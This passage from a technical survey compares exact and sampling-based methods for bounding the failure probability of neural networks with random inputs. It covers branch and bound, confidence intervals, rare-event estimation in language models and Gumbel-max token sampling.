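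| 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | fails | 0.0668 | 0.1587 |
| 1 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0 | safe except at z = 1.5 | 0.0668 | 0.0668 |

After the cuts at 1 and 2, the failure probability lies between 0.0228 and 0.1587. The cut at 1.5 gives the exact value.

Treating the box from 1 to 1.5 as safe in the last row is sound, because its only failing draw, z = 1.5, has probability zero. But PV's rule requires a safe box's highest value to be strictly below 0, so PV would keep splitting this box, and the upper bound would approach 0.0668 without reaching it.

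A boundary rarely falls exactly on a cut. If failure began at z = 1.6, one undecided box would always remain, but each bisection would halve its width. After ten bisections of the box from 1 to 2, the undecided box would have a probability of about 0.0001.

### When the bounds are certain to meet

Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is complete under conditions on both the program and the problem. The range computed by bound propagation must shrink to a single value as the box shrinks to a point, as it does with interval arithmetic and CROWN. The splitting rule must keep splitting every coordinate, and the selection rule must eventually select every box that has positive probability. Their convergence lemma swaps the conditions on these two rules, clearly by mistake, but the proof uses them correctly.

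The problem must satisfy two more conditions. The failure probability must differ from ε, as completeness claims usually require, and the probability that the output is exactly 0 must be zero. A ReLU network can break the second condition because its output can be constant over a whole region. The small network's output is constant for z below −0.5, but its value there is −2, so this region causes no trouble. If the threshold were also −2, PV might never settle the region. Shifting the threshold slightly would fix this.

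Always cutting the longest side satisfies the splitting condition. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues used a rule called BaBSB, which tries a cut along each coordinate using quickly computed interval bounds and chooses the one expected to give the clearest answer. BaBSB does not satisfy the condition, so the completeness theorem does not cover the configuration they timed, although the bounds it produces are sound. A variant that uses BaBSB but cuts the longest side at every k-th split is complete and performed about as well.

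### Covering every conditioning input

PV and the other splitting tools discussed here bound a probability for one random input. None accepts a set X of conditioning inputs that the guarantee must cover. The extension below is derived from PV's rules, and none of the published tools implements it.

Divide X into cells X₁, X₂ and so on. For each cell, divide the latent space into boxes, and run bound propagation on the cell and the box together. If f is below 0 for every x in the cell and every z in the box, the box is safe for that cell. Then

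uⱼ = 1 − P(boxes that are safe for Xⱼ);

pointwise failure probability over X ≤ the largest uⱼ.

A cell is finished once its uⱼ is at or below ε, so the verifier needs to split only the remaining cells, along either x or z. To disprove the property, it can fix a single x and run PV as usual. For the joint failure probability, a latent box counts as safe only if it is safe for every cell.

In the small network, one cell is enough. For x in [0, 0.5] and z below 1.5, x + z stays below 2 and the output is safe, so the failure probability is at most 0.0668. For z above 2, every x in the cell fails, so the failure probability is at least 0.0228 throughout the cell. PV at x = 0.5 alone then shows that the largest failure probability is 0.0668.

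Feeding x to PV as another uniformly distributed random input would be a mistake, because PV would then bound the average failure probability over X, which is 0.042 in this network.

Cells also help when different inputs fail on different draws. In the earlier example, where failure means |x − z| < 0.1, the linear dual could not go below 0.544 even on a cell of width 0.02. Separate boxes can certify the safe draws on both sides of the failing ones, so with 300 such cells the upper bound approaches 0.088.

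### How the cost grows with dimension

The number of boxes depends mainly on the boundary between safe and failing draws. If this boundary is a smooth surface in d dimensions and the boxes along it have side h, about 1/hᵈ⁻¹ boxes touch it. Each has a probability proportional to hᵈ, so the undecided probability, which is the gap between the bounds, is proportional to h. Halving the gap therefore takes about 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many boxes, which is a factor of 2 in two dimensions, 16 in five and about two billion in 32. This estimate assumes that the boundary depends on all the coordinates. If it depends on only a few, a good splitting rule leaves the others uncut.

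Boetius and colleagues published results that allow a rough check. The collision-avoidance networks from the earlier tests, known as ACAS Xu, have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For three of these networks and uniformly distributed inputs, PV's bounds on the share of unsafe inputs tightened as follows, on a desktop computer without a graphics card:

| Network | After 10 seconds (%) | After 1 minute (%) | After 1 hour (%) | Exact value (%) |
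|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17 to 2.92 | 0.61 to 2.26 | 1.12 to 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 4,9 | 0.00 to 3.31 | 0.00 to 1.55 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 5,8 | 0.90 to 4.13 | 1.55 to 3.10 | 1.97 to 2.57 | 2.20 |

If time is proportional to the number of boxes, running 60 times as long should shrink the gap by a factor of 60^¼, or 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the gap shrank by factors of 2.6, 7.4 and 2.6. The exact values come from a counting tool by Marzari and colleagues, which took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network on faster hardware.

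PV's best-known result is a comparison with SpaceScanner, an earlier verifier by Converse and colleagues that divides the input space into polytopes. The task was to bound the probability of each of the five possible advisories around 25 reference inputs of one ACAS Xu network. PV took 21 seconds on average over the 125 problems, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209 seconds. Converse and colleagues reported an average of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner.

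The speed-up is probably real but less exact than those figures suggest. SpaceScanner's code is not public, so its time comes from the original paper and was measured on a faster computer. The reference inputs also differ, because Boetius and colleagues had to draw new ones at random. Only two of the five inputs varied, by up to 5% of their range, so the splitting was in two dimensions.

In their own benchmark, MiniACSIncome, the task is to verify that an income classifier with ten hidden neurons treats men and women alike. The classifier uses between one and eight discrete census variables, which have 38,000 possible combinations for four variables and 2.4 billion for eight. PV solved each problem with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four variables, networks with up to 10,000 neurons took hardly longer to verify than small ones.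 Boetius and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to harder data, since the task did not require a more complicated decision boundary in the larger networks.

### Splitting on the sign of a hidden unit

Boxes fit a slanted boundary poorly. The earlier decoder with ten latent coordinates has such a boundary, and a single linear bound gives its exact failure probability of 0.00135. A uniform grid of boxes with side 0.1, from −5 to 5 on each axis, would contain 10²⁰ boxes and prove an upper bound of only about 0.0022. PV would use larger boxes away from the boundary but would still need an enormous number along it.

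BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras's method, keeps the linear bounds but splits on the signs of ReLU inputs instead of along the latent axes. Bound propagation has to relax a ReLU only if its input could be either positive or negative. BaB-prob picks such a hidden unit and creates two branches, one where the unit's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The ReLU is exactly linear in each branch, so all later bounds get tighter.

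A branch is thus a list of units with assigned signs. Bound propagation gives linear functions of z below and above f, and below and above the input t of each listed unit. Written for failure, the bounds on the probability that a draw both lies in the branch and fails are

upper bound = P(upper function of f ≥ 0, upper function of t ≥ 0 for each unit assigned "positive", lower function of t < 0 for each unit assigned "negative");

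lower bound = P(lower function of f ≥ 0, lower function of t ≥ 0 for each unit assigned "positive", upper function of t < 0 for each unit assigned "negative").

Every failing draw in the branch meets all the conditions in the upper bound, and every draw that meets all the conditions in the lower bound lies in the branch and fails. The proof goes layer by layer, because the linear functions for one layer are valid only where the assigned signs in the earlier layers hold. Adding up the bounds for all the branches gives bounds on the total failure probability. BaB-prob then splits the branch with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds.

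The small network needs only one split for the bounds to meet. At x = 0.5, with z between −3 and 3, the hidden value t = 0.5 + z lies between −2.5 and 3.5. The linear relaxation gives f ≤ 0.583z − 0.25, which reaches zero at z = 0.43. If all draws of z outside this range count as failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.337. The lower bound, from ReLU(t) ≥ t, is 0.0668. After the split, f is −2 in the negative branch, so failures occur only in the positive branch, where f = z − 1.5 and both bounds equal 0.0668.

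A network has finitely many units, so BaB-prob fixes the sign of every open unit after finitely many splits. No relaxation is then needed, and the bounds of every branch are exact. BaB-prob is therefore complete for ReLU networks, even when the true probability equals the required one, a case that PV has to exclude. Its worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of open units.

### Choosing the unit

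Splitting on a unit helps little if the linear functions leave its sign unclear for many draws, because those draws count towards the upper bounds of both branches. Wang and Tsiotras therefore define a unit's uncertainty level as the probability that its upper linear function is at least zero while its lower one is negative.

One version of BaB-prob always splits a unit in the earliest layer that still has an open one. The signs of all units in earlier layers are fixed, so the unit's input is an exact linear function of z and its uncertainty level is zero. The other version ranks units by BaBSR, a score from worst-case verification that estimates how much a split would tighten the bound on f, and splits the highest-scoring unit whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01.

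Working through the layers in order was generally better on fully connected networks, but the scored version was better on convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of units in one layer. On those networks, it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits.

### Where each kind of splitting works

Wang and Tsiotras also ran PV in the tests that compared BaB-prob with PROVEN, using an RTX 4090 graphics card and the same limit of 120 seconds per problem. The tests included image classifiers and benchmarks from the 2025 international neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. The table gives the share of problems solved and, in brackets, the average time in seconds, with unsolved problems counted as 120 seconds.

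| Network | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob, layers in order | BaB-prob, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP linearizenn | 4 | 100% (0.1) | 95% (21) | 82% (42) |
| VNN-COMP ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% (15) | 48% (64) | 48% (66) |
| VNN-COMP cersyve (control) | 2–5 | 92% (20) | 100% (9) | 100% (13) |
| VNN-COMP safenlp | 30 | 42% (74) | 99% (3) | 100% (1) |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 40% (72) | 100% (3) | 100% (1) |
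| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% (112) | 57% (65) | 20% (103) |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 64 channels | 784 | 0% (120) | 47% (70) | 57% (62) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 43% (68) | 100% (7) | 83% (23) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 0% (120) | 13% (108) | 33% (85) |
| VNN-COMP CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7% (112) | 52% (60) | 57% (57) |

With four or five inputs, PV is usually the better choice, although BaB-prob performed better on the control tasks. With 30 or more inputs, BaB-prob performs much better.

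PV's average times show that its splitting achieved little on images. On the MNIST network with two layers of 1,024, it failed on 60% of the problems. Counting each failure as 120 seconds accounts for its whole average of 72 seconds, so the problems it solved must have taken a few hundredths of a second. The same is true of its results on the other MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Part of the reason may be that both programs processed only four boxes or branches at a time in these tests, whereas PV's design relies on large batches, though no realistic batch size would make up for having to split 784 dimensions.

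On the CIFAR-100 networks, PROVEN's single linear bound settled 49% of the problems in 0.2 seconds, but a minute of splitting with BaB-prob added at most eight percentage points.

### Cutting along the boundary

Bisection ignores where the boundary is, so Li and colleagues use random samples to look for it before they cut. Their method draws points in the most probable undecided box, runs the network on them, and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the threshold. It then fits a regression tree, a model that predicts the output through a series of yes-or-no tests on single coordinates. The tree's leaves divide the box into smaller boxes, which Li and colleagues call probabilistic hulls, and CROWN checks each one. In the small network, the first tree would probably cut close to z = 1.5, whereas PV needs four cuts to get there.

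The samples only decide where to cut, and CROWN proves the result for each hull, so the bounds hold whichever samples are drawn. The search covers a large box containing more than 99.999% of the probability. The method adds up the probabilities of the safe hulls to get the lower bound and subtracts those of the unsafe hulls from 1 to get the upper bound. The probability outside the box stays in the gap between the two, so the bounds remain sound.

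On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the hulls left gaps of 0.015 to 0.076 between the bounds after 47 to 386 seconds on an RTX 4090. ProbStars, the polytope method of Tran and colleagues, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 after 145 to 747 seconds on several processor cores. For all nine networks, the hulls gave a better upper limit on the failure probability, which is the limit that certifies a property. For network 1,6, the upper limit was 0.015 with the hulls and 0.066 with ProbStars. ProbStars gave the better lower limit on eight of the nine, though it computes probabilities numerically, without a guarantee.

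Li and colleagues also report that branch and bound, for which they cite PV, exceeded two hours on each of these networks. However, their version always bisects the longest side, while Boetius and colleagues ran PV with BaBSB, so the result is weak evidence about PV as published. Li and colleagues also chose the settings for their own method from 250 combinations tried on network 1,6, one of the nine. In a second comparison, on networks with the smooth tanh activation, the hulls left gaps of 0.014 to 0.078, and bisection left gaps of 0.016 to 0.232 within its 30-minute limit.

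The problem was already difficult with nine inputs. On a controller that lands a rocket, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, the method finished in 13 to 34 seconds but left gaps of 0.08 to 0.65 between the bounds. These runs ignored undecided boxes with a probability below 0.001, and splitting those boxes too would have taken longer but narrowed the gaps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation still grows exponentially with dimension in the worst case.

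### Integrating over every activation pattern

Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, aim to compute exact probabilities for a much wider range of models. They write the network as a logical formula in which each ReLU is an if-then-else statement, and describe the distribution by a density that may be defined differently in different regions. Each consistent choice of branches corresponds to a polytope, and the method sums the density's integrals over the polytopes of failing draws.

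For a ReLU network, this is close to BaB-prob with every open unit split from the start. The approach also covers decision trees, random forests and combinations of models. The input distribution can be a model learned from data.

The main example is a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than 35,000 dollars from hours worked, experience and hourly wage. It has two hidden layers of eight neurons and an accuracy of 0.9. The prediction should rise with the hourly wage, but an exact calculation showed that the network trained on unbiased data violated this rule on 20% of the input volume. A network trained on data that penalised women's wages learned the rule correctly, but it became markedly less fair to women as training went on, even though sex was not one of its inputs.

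To check such a rule, the method makes a second copy of the model and renames all its variables, so the two inputs are drawn independently. The copy doubles the dimension, and the method then measures how often random pairs break the rule. For a neural process, the two copies would have to share z, so only x should be renamed.

Morettin and colleagues identify two obstacles to verifying larger models. The number of polytopes can become very large, and counting them is #P-hard. Integrating over even one polytope is also hard, since computing its volume exactly or with a guaranteed error bound is NP-hard. Their prototype addresses only the first obstacle. It uses bound propagation to remove ReLUs whose sign is fixed, splits the problem into up to 16 parts, and stops once the solved parts together reach the required probability. They report that this significantly reduces running time.

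Most exact solvers of this kind need piecewise polynomial densities, and a Gaussian density is not piecewise polynomial. A strict guarantee for Gaussian z would therefore have to include the error of a polynomial approximation. The alternative, Monte Carlo integration, gives only a confidence guarantee.

### Whether the proofs survive the numerics

BaB-prob's theorems assume exact branch probabilities. The erfc formula gives these for one linear condition, but not for several at once. Boetius and colleagues gave this as the reason splitting on hidden units would be hard to use for probabilities.

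Wang and Tsiotras estimate each branch probability from 100,000 random samples. Their published results are thus confidence guarantees, although the method on paper is sound. If P̂ is the estimated lower bound on the probability of success and η the required value, they compute the confidence as

1 − exp(−N(P̂ − η)² / (2V + ⅔(P̂ − η))),

where N is 100,000 and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all branches, with p the probability of each. For η = 0.95 and a confidence of 99.99%, P̂ has to reach 0.953 if there is one branch. If there are very many small branches it has to reach about 0.963, because each one adds its own sampling error.

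The stated confidence is somewhat too high. V should contain the true probabilities, but the program uses the estimates. More seriously, if the confidence is still too low, the program keeps running and tests again, and each new test is another chance to pass by luck. Wang and Tsiotras also count a problem as solved if time runs out after a decision but before the confidence reaches 99.99%, which happened in fewer than 0.5% of cases. These problems probably don't change the comparison with PV, because the differences there are large.

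With a single x, sending 100,000 draws straight through the network would give the same kind of guarantee as BaB-prob with far less work. Splitting offers more only if BaB-prob's linear bounds also cover a set of conditioning inputs, or if the branch probabilities have guaranteed error limits. Simple limits exist, since the probability that several conditions all hold is at most the smallest of their separate probabilities and at least 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that each one fails. Every term is an exact normal probability, so these limits would be sound. They would also be loose, and nobody has tested whether they would be tight enough.

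Truncation affects the guarantee much less. In a test on toy networks, Wang and Tsiotras restricted the Gaussian to a ball that contains 99.7% of its probability. A success probability of 0.95 for the restricted noise guarantees at least 0.95 × 0.997 ≈ 0.947 for the full Gaussian.

PV and the hulls avoid the integration problem because they use only boxes, but rounding errors can still affect their results. Boetius and colleagues state that a practical tool must allow for floating-point errors and that theirs does not. An error in the network's computed output range could make a box look safe when its true highest value is just above zero. Rounding can also affect the sum of the probabilities. Just below 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a program that computes the upper bound by subtracting from 1 in single precision cannot reliably certify a failure probability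 of 10⁻⁹. In double precision, the spacing is about 10⁻¹⁶.

For ε = 0.01, these errors are far too small to matter unless a box lies almost exactly on the threshold. For very small ε, the verifier can account for them by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and by adding up the probabilities of the undecided and failing boxes instead of subtracting those of the safe boxes from 1. Even then, the proof would apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to the deployed network, which also rounds.

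### What changes for a decoder

The tests described here used classifiers, controllers and random forests with random inputs; none used a decoder. Once x is fixed, a ReLU decoder is also a network with a Gaussian input, so PV, BaB-prob and the hull method could run on it unchanged. The results for five inputs suggest that PV could handle decoders with a few latent coordinates.

The image results are less encouraging than they look, because the noise in those tests was tiny. For MNIST, Wang and Tsiotras chose it so that 99.7% of draws fell within a ball of radius 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 0.0007 per pixel. With so little noise, most hidden units have a fixed sign, and BaB-prob has to split only the few that don't. A latent variable has a standard deviation of 1 and has to change the output visibly, so many more units can probably change sign. The neural process that Dvijotham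 and colleagues verified has 192 hidden units. A single run of bound propagation would be enough to count how many of them can change sign between z = −3 and z = 3, and the count would give a first indication of whether BaB-prob could improve on their linear bound.

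## Guarantees from random samples

For a fixed conditioning input, anyone who can run the decoder can bound its failure probability without analysing its weights. They draw the latent variable z many times, run the decoder on each draw and count the failures. The draws are independent and each fails with the same unknown probability p, so the count follows a binomial distribution.

### From a count to a bound

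The Clopper–Pearson interval gives lower and upper limits on the failure probability p after k failures in n draws. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and the lower limit is the value at which k or more would have probability δ/2. The interval misses the true p with probability at most δ, provided the tester fixes n in advance.

Suppose 10,000 draws of the small network at x = 0.5 produce 668 failures. At 99.99% confidence (δ = 0.0001), p lies between roughly 0.057 and 0.077. A certificate needs only the upper limit, so the tester can assign all of δ to that side, which lowers the limit to 0.0766. The exact value of p is 0.0668. The gap between the limit and the exact value shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws, and certifying a limit of 0.07 would take about 90,000 draws.

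If no draw fails, the calculation is simpler. A network with a failure probability above ε produces n clean draws with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

If n independent random samples all satisfy the property, the failure probability is at most ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ. At 99.99% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 9.21, so bounding the failure probability by 0.01 takes about 921 samples with no failures, and bounding it by one in a million takes about 9.2 million.

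A good network can easily fail this test. If the true failure probability is one in ten million, a tenth of the allowed limit, the network gets through all 9.2 million draws without a failure only 40% of the time. A test that allows up to three failures in 15.9 million draws gives the same guarantee, and this network passes it 92% of the time.

These formulas do not depend on the number of latent coordinates, so a decoder with 32 coordinates needs as many draws as a decoder with one. The computation required for splitting boxes, by contrast, grows exponentially with dimension.

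A smaller ε requires more samples. Mangal and colleagues warn that rare violations can require a prohibitive number, and suggest using symbolic analysis to avoid redundant ones. Branch and bound could do this for a decoder. Suppose it proves that all failures lie in a few undecided boxes with a total probability of 0.0001. The tester then draws z only from those boxes and needs to show that the failure probability there is at most 0.01. This takes 921 draws without a failure, instead of 9.2 million.

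### Covering a set of conditioning inputs

The guarantees above apply to a single x. That is enough to refute the property, because if the lower limit at any one x exceeds ε, so does the pointwise failure probability there, at the stated confidence. Certifying the property requires covering all of X. The sampling methods in the literature below have no separate conditioning input, but elementary arguments give three ways to add one.

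If X is a finite list, such as 1,000 class labels for an image generator, the tester can check each label with an error probability of δ/1,000. By the union bound, the chance that any of the 1,000 resulting bounds is wrong is at most δ. For ε = 0.01, each label then needs 1,612 draws without a failure instead of 921. The largest of these bounds limits the pointwise failure probability. To bound the joint failure probability, the tester runs every label on the same draw of z and counts the draw as a failure if any label fails. This is a single test, so δ needs no correction.

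An interval contains infinitely many inputs, and testing a grid of points can't rule out failures between them unless the output changes slowly. If f has Lipschitz constant L in x, then for fixed z, moving x by a distance r changes f by at most Lr. When every x in X lies within r of a grid point, the tester counts a draw as a failure at that point if f ≥ −Lr. For the small network, L = 1. With grid points at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, and r = 0.05, the point 0.45 fails when z ≥ 1.5, which has exact probability 0.0668.

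The largest bound over the grid points is again an upper bound on the pointwise probability, and counting the draws that fail at at least one grid point bounds the joint probability. But L must hold for every z, and a proved L for a deep network is often very loose. The grid also grows exponentially with the dimension of x. With ten points per side, a ten-dimensional x needs ten billion grid points.

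The third way is to run a sound verifier over x for each sampled z. With z fixed, bound propagation gives an upper limit on f for every x in X, and the draw is clean only if that limit is below zero. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit then bounds the joint failure probability. This method needs no truncation box because it propagates only X. Draws that the verifier cannot settle count as failures, so a loose verifier limits how low the bound can go, however many draws the tester makes. Dividing X into small cells brings the largest per-cell bound closer to the pointwise probability, as it does for the linear dual.

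### Failures too rare to sample

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a sequence of more likely ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. The algorithm draws N inputs and sets a first level that the top 10% of outputs reach. It discards the other inputs, copies the remaining ones until there are N again, and moves each copy at random many times without letting its output drop below the level. The moves use the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which accepts or rejects each step so that the inputs keep the right distribution above the level. The algorithm then sets a higher level and repeats the process until it reaches the failure threshold.

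If the threshold for the small network at x = 0.5 is raised from 2 to 4, failure means z ≥ 3.5. The first three levels correspond to z = 1.28, 2.33 and 3.09, and each keeps a tenth of the remaining draws. Of the draws above 3.09, 23% fail, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.00023.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network with six inputs. Formal verification had already shown violations exist for 172 of them. Splitting found violations for all 172 in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about 3 minutes and missed the eight rarest. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

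These results support the method's accuracy, but it produces an estimate, not a guarantee. The estimate is unbiased only if the random moves sample perfectly at every level, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that real chains do not. If failures occupy a narrow spike that can't be detected from nearby outputs, the surviving draws may all move toward higher outputs elsewhere. The algorithm also returns zero once its running estimate drops below a cut-off. In one experiment the cut-off was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is too small to check with any feasible number of plain draws. If the method finds a failing input, that proves failure is possible, but not that its probability exceeds ε.

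Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and weights each failure by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. With the threshold at 4, the tester could draw z from a normal distribution with mean 3.5, where half the draws fail. About 400 draws then give a standard error of 10%, which would take about 430,000 draws from the original distribution. But if the network also failed for z below −3.5, the tester would almost never draw such values, and the estimate would nearly always be half the true value.

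*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for estimating how often a transformer gives a particular token the highest score on random input text. The transformers had one, two or four layers. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. The reference values came from 4.3 billion samples. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ gets the highest score about four times in that many samples, so the smallest reference values are uncertain by about half.

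One importance sampler raises the probability of tokens that increase the target's score, treating each position separately. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that jointly affect the score. Both have to find actual inputs that produce the rare output.

Quadratic logit decomposition avoids that search. It splits the model's last hidden vector into a part along one chosen direction and an uncorrelated remainder, then combines the first part from each sample with the remainder from every sample. This turns n samples into n² artificial vectors, and the method estimates the target's probability as the share of these vectors that produce it. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

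Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beat this kind of extrapolation and that both beat plain sampling. But they adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know these probabilities in deployment. They report that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest targets, while the decomposition tends to overestimate.

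Their own method applies multilevel splitting to the last hidden vector instead of the input text. It had lower bias than the decomposition and beat it on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition could score better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is safer for a verifier, but this tendency does not guarantee an upper bound. The splitting method is unbiased only if the distribution it fits to the hidden vectors is correct.

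### Boxes that are probably safe

ε-ProVe uses clean draws to find safe regions as well as their total size. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, start with one box of inputs and run the network on 3,500 random points in it. If all are safe, the program labels the box safe, and if all are unsafe, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats. This is branch and bound with samples in place of bound propagation.

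ε-ProVe guarantees, with probability at least 99.9%, that no more than 0.5% of any box it labels safe is unsafe. It draws enough samples per box for this guarantee to hold across up to 10,000 boxes together. On one network with two inputs, it labelled 78.5% of the inputs safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%. For a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, it labelled the entire domain safe, and a sound verifier confirmed this, although ε-ProVe's own guarantee still allows 0.5% of the inputs to fail. Reducing that limit to one in a million would take about 16 million draws per box.

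If x is one of the sampled coordinates, the exceptions could all lie in one narrow range of x. The guarantee therefore bounds only an average over X, as PV's guarantee would.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses RF-ProVe to approximate a preimage, the set of inputs that a network maps to a chosen output. RF-ProVe trains a collection of decision trees on 20,000 labelled samples, uses them to propose boxes, and checks each promising box with new samples. On an aircraft-rendezvous task with a coverage target of 90%, it covered 90.1% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. PREMAP, a sound method, covered 78.7% with 1,002 boxes in 656 seconds.

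Checking the boxes on new samples matters because the trees choose boxes that look pure on the training samples. On that task, 3.4% of the returned volume was wrong without the check and 0.3% with it. The program still skips the check when a box already contains enough training samples, even though the zero-failure rule does not apply to samples that helped to choose the box.

The stated 99.9% confidence also applies to each box separately. With 1,024 candidate boxes and an error probability of 0.001 each, the union bound on the chance of any error exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee for all the boxes together. Doubling the draws per box from 1,379 to about 2,760 would be enough for 99.9% confidence across all 1,024.

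### Sampled ranges in bound propagation

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which replaces the verifier's guaranteed range for each hidden value with the lowest and highest values seen in a sample. This makes the ReLU relaxations tighter. In a toy network whose true output range is −33 to 18.9, CROWN gives bounds of −42 to 24.3 and PT-LiRPA gives −34.4 to 24.2.

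The basic guarantee is that, at a chosen confidence level, the resulting linear bound holds for at least a fraction R of inputs. This is useful for a random z, because the remaining 1 − R can be added to the failure bound. The guarantee is not enough for a conditioning input, since the exceptions may be the inputs that matter.

The published sample size is also too small. The formula accounts for only one end of each hidden value's range, not both. Covering 95% of future values with 95% confidence takes 59 draws for one end and 93 for both. In the toy example, Marzari and colleagues use 10,000 draws and claim 99% confidence with R = 0.999. Counting only the four hidden neurons, their formula requires about 24,000 draws for each, and covering both ends takes about 33,000.

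They also offer two ways to extend the guarantee to every input. One uses a Lipschitz constant, but the number of draws it needs grows exponentially with the input dimension, because finding an extreme value requires a draw close to the point where it occurs. Estimating a probability by sampling, in contrast, works equally well in any dimension. The other method extends each range beyond the sampled values by an amount based on the gap between the two most extreme ones. It uses extreme-value theory, which describes the tails of large samples under assumptions about their shape. Its stated confidence depends on those assumptions, unlike that of the Clopper–Pearson interval.

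Marzari and colleagues report certified radii up to 3.31 times those of earlier probabilistic methods and up to 3.62 times those of worst-case verifiers. Their guarantee is weaker than the ones they compare it with, which accounts for part of the gain.

### Is a confidence guarantee worth less than a proof?

Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty for critical uses such as medicine and autonomous flight. They also dispute that such bounds have to be slow to compute, and report that PV compares favourably even with ε-ProVe. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications tolerate some risk, and that full verification is usually neither necessary nor achievable. The PT-LiRPA paper describes the two kinds of method as "fundamentally different in nature" and presents its own as a complement to sound verifiers, for problems on which they fail.

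A guarantee from sampling can be wrong with probability δ, but this is a weak reason to insist on a proof. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹² only triples the number of samples that must be drawn without a violation, and at 10⁻¹² a bug in the verifier is a more likely source of error than an unlucky sample. Sampling also tests the program that will actually run, including its rounding, while many proofs assume exact arithmetic.

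For a single output, δ hardly matters if it is smaller than ε. Suppose a network must pass the zero-failure test before it produces one output. If its failure probability is at most ε, that output fails with probability at most ε. If its failure probability is higher, it passes the test with probability at most δ. The chance that it passes and then fails is therefore at most the larger of ε and δ. Over many outputs, δ matters more, because a network that passed by luck keeps its high failure rate on every run.

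Repeated testing is a more serious problem. A developer whose network is only just worse than ε can rerun a test with δ = 10⁻⁴ until it passes, and has about a 63% chance of at least one pass in 10,000 attempts. Repeated searching doesn't make a sound proof less reliable. A confidence guarantee therefore requires either trust in the tester or both a record of every test and random draws that the developer cannot choose.

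For a single x and ε = 0.01, a proof adds little to about a thousand random draws with no violations. A proof is worth the extra effort when the guarantee has to cover a continuous set X, when ε is so small that sampling would require billions of draws, or when the people relying on the result cannot check how the sampling was done.

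## Models that draw a random value at every step

The decoders discussed so far draw z once and then compute the output deterministically. A language model draws a new random value for every token (a word or part of a word), and many diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in small steps, add fresh noise at each step. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) describes both as alternating a deterministic operation with a random one. Both fit the form f(x, z) if x is the prompt and z is the whole sequence of draws. The failure probability is defined as before, but z gets longer with every token or denoising step.

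### Token sampling as a function of noise

In each forward pass, a language model reads the prompt and the tokens generated so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler then draws a token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model runs again.

The Gumbel-max trick moves the randomness into independent noise. For each token i with probability pᵢ, draw Uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then choose the token with the largest score

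ln pᵢ + Gᵢ, where Gᵢ = −ln(−ln Uᵢ).

This picks token i with probability exactly pᵢ. To see why, let Eᵢ = −ln Uᵢ, which has an exponential distribution with rate 1. The score equals −ln(Eᵢ/pᵢ), so the token with the smallest ratio Eᵢ/pᵢ wins. That ratio is exponential with rate pᵢ, and the chance that it is the smallest is

∫ pᵢ exp(−pᵢt) × exp(−(1 − pᵢ)t) dt = ∫ pᵢ exp(−t) dt = pᵢ, for t from 0 to ∞.

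The first factor is the density of the ratio at t, and the second is the probability that all the other ratios are larger. For example, suppose tokens a, b and c have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the draws are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. The ratios are 1.72, 0.53 and 6.93, so the sampler picks b.

Once the noise is fixed, it determines the whole response. If f(x, z) is ½ when the response breaks the property and −½ when it does not, the failure event has the usual form. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 32-token response uses 4.8 million noise values.

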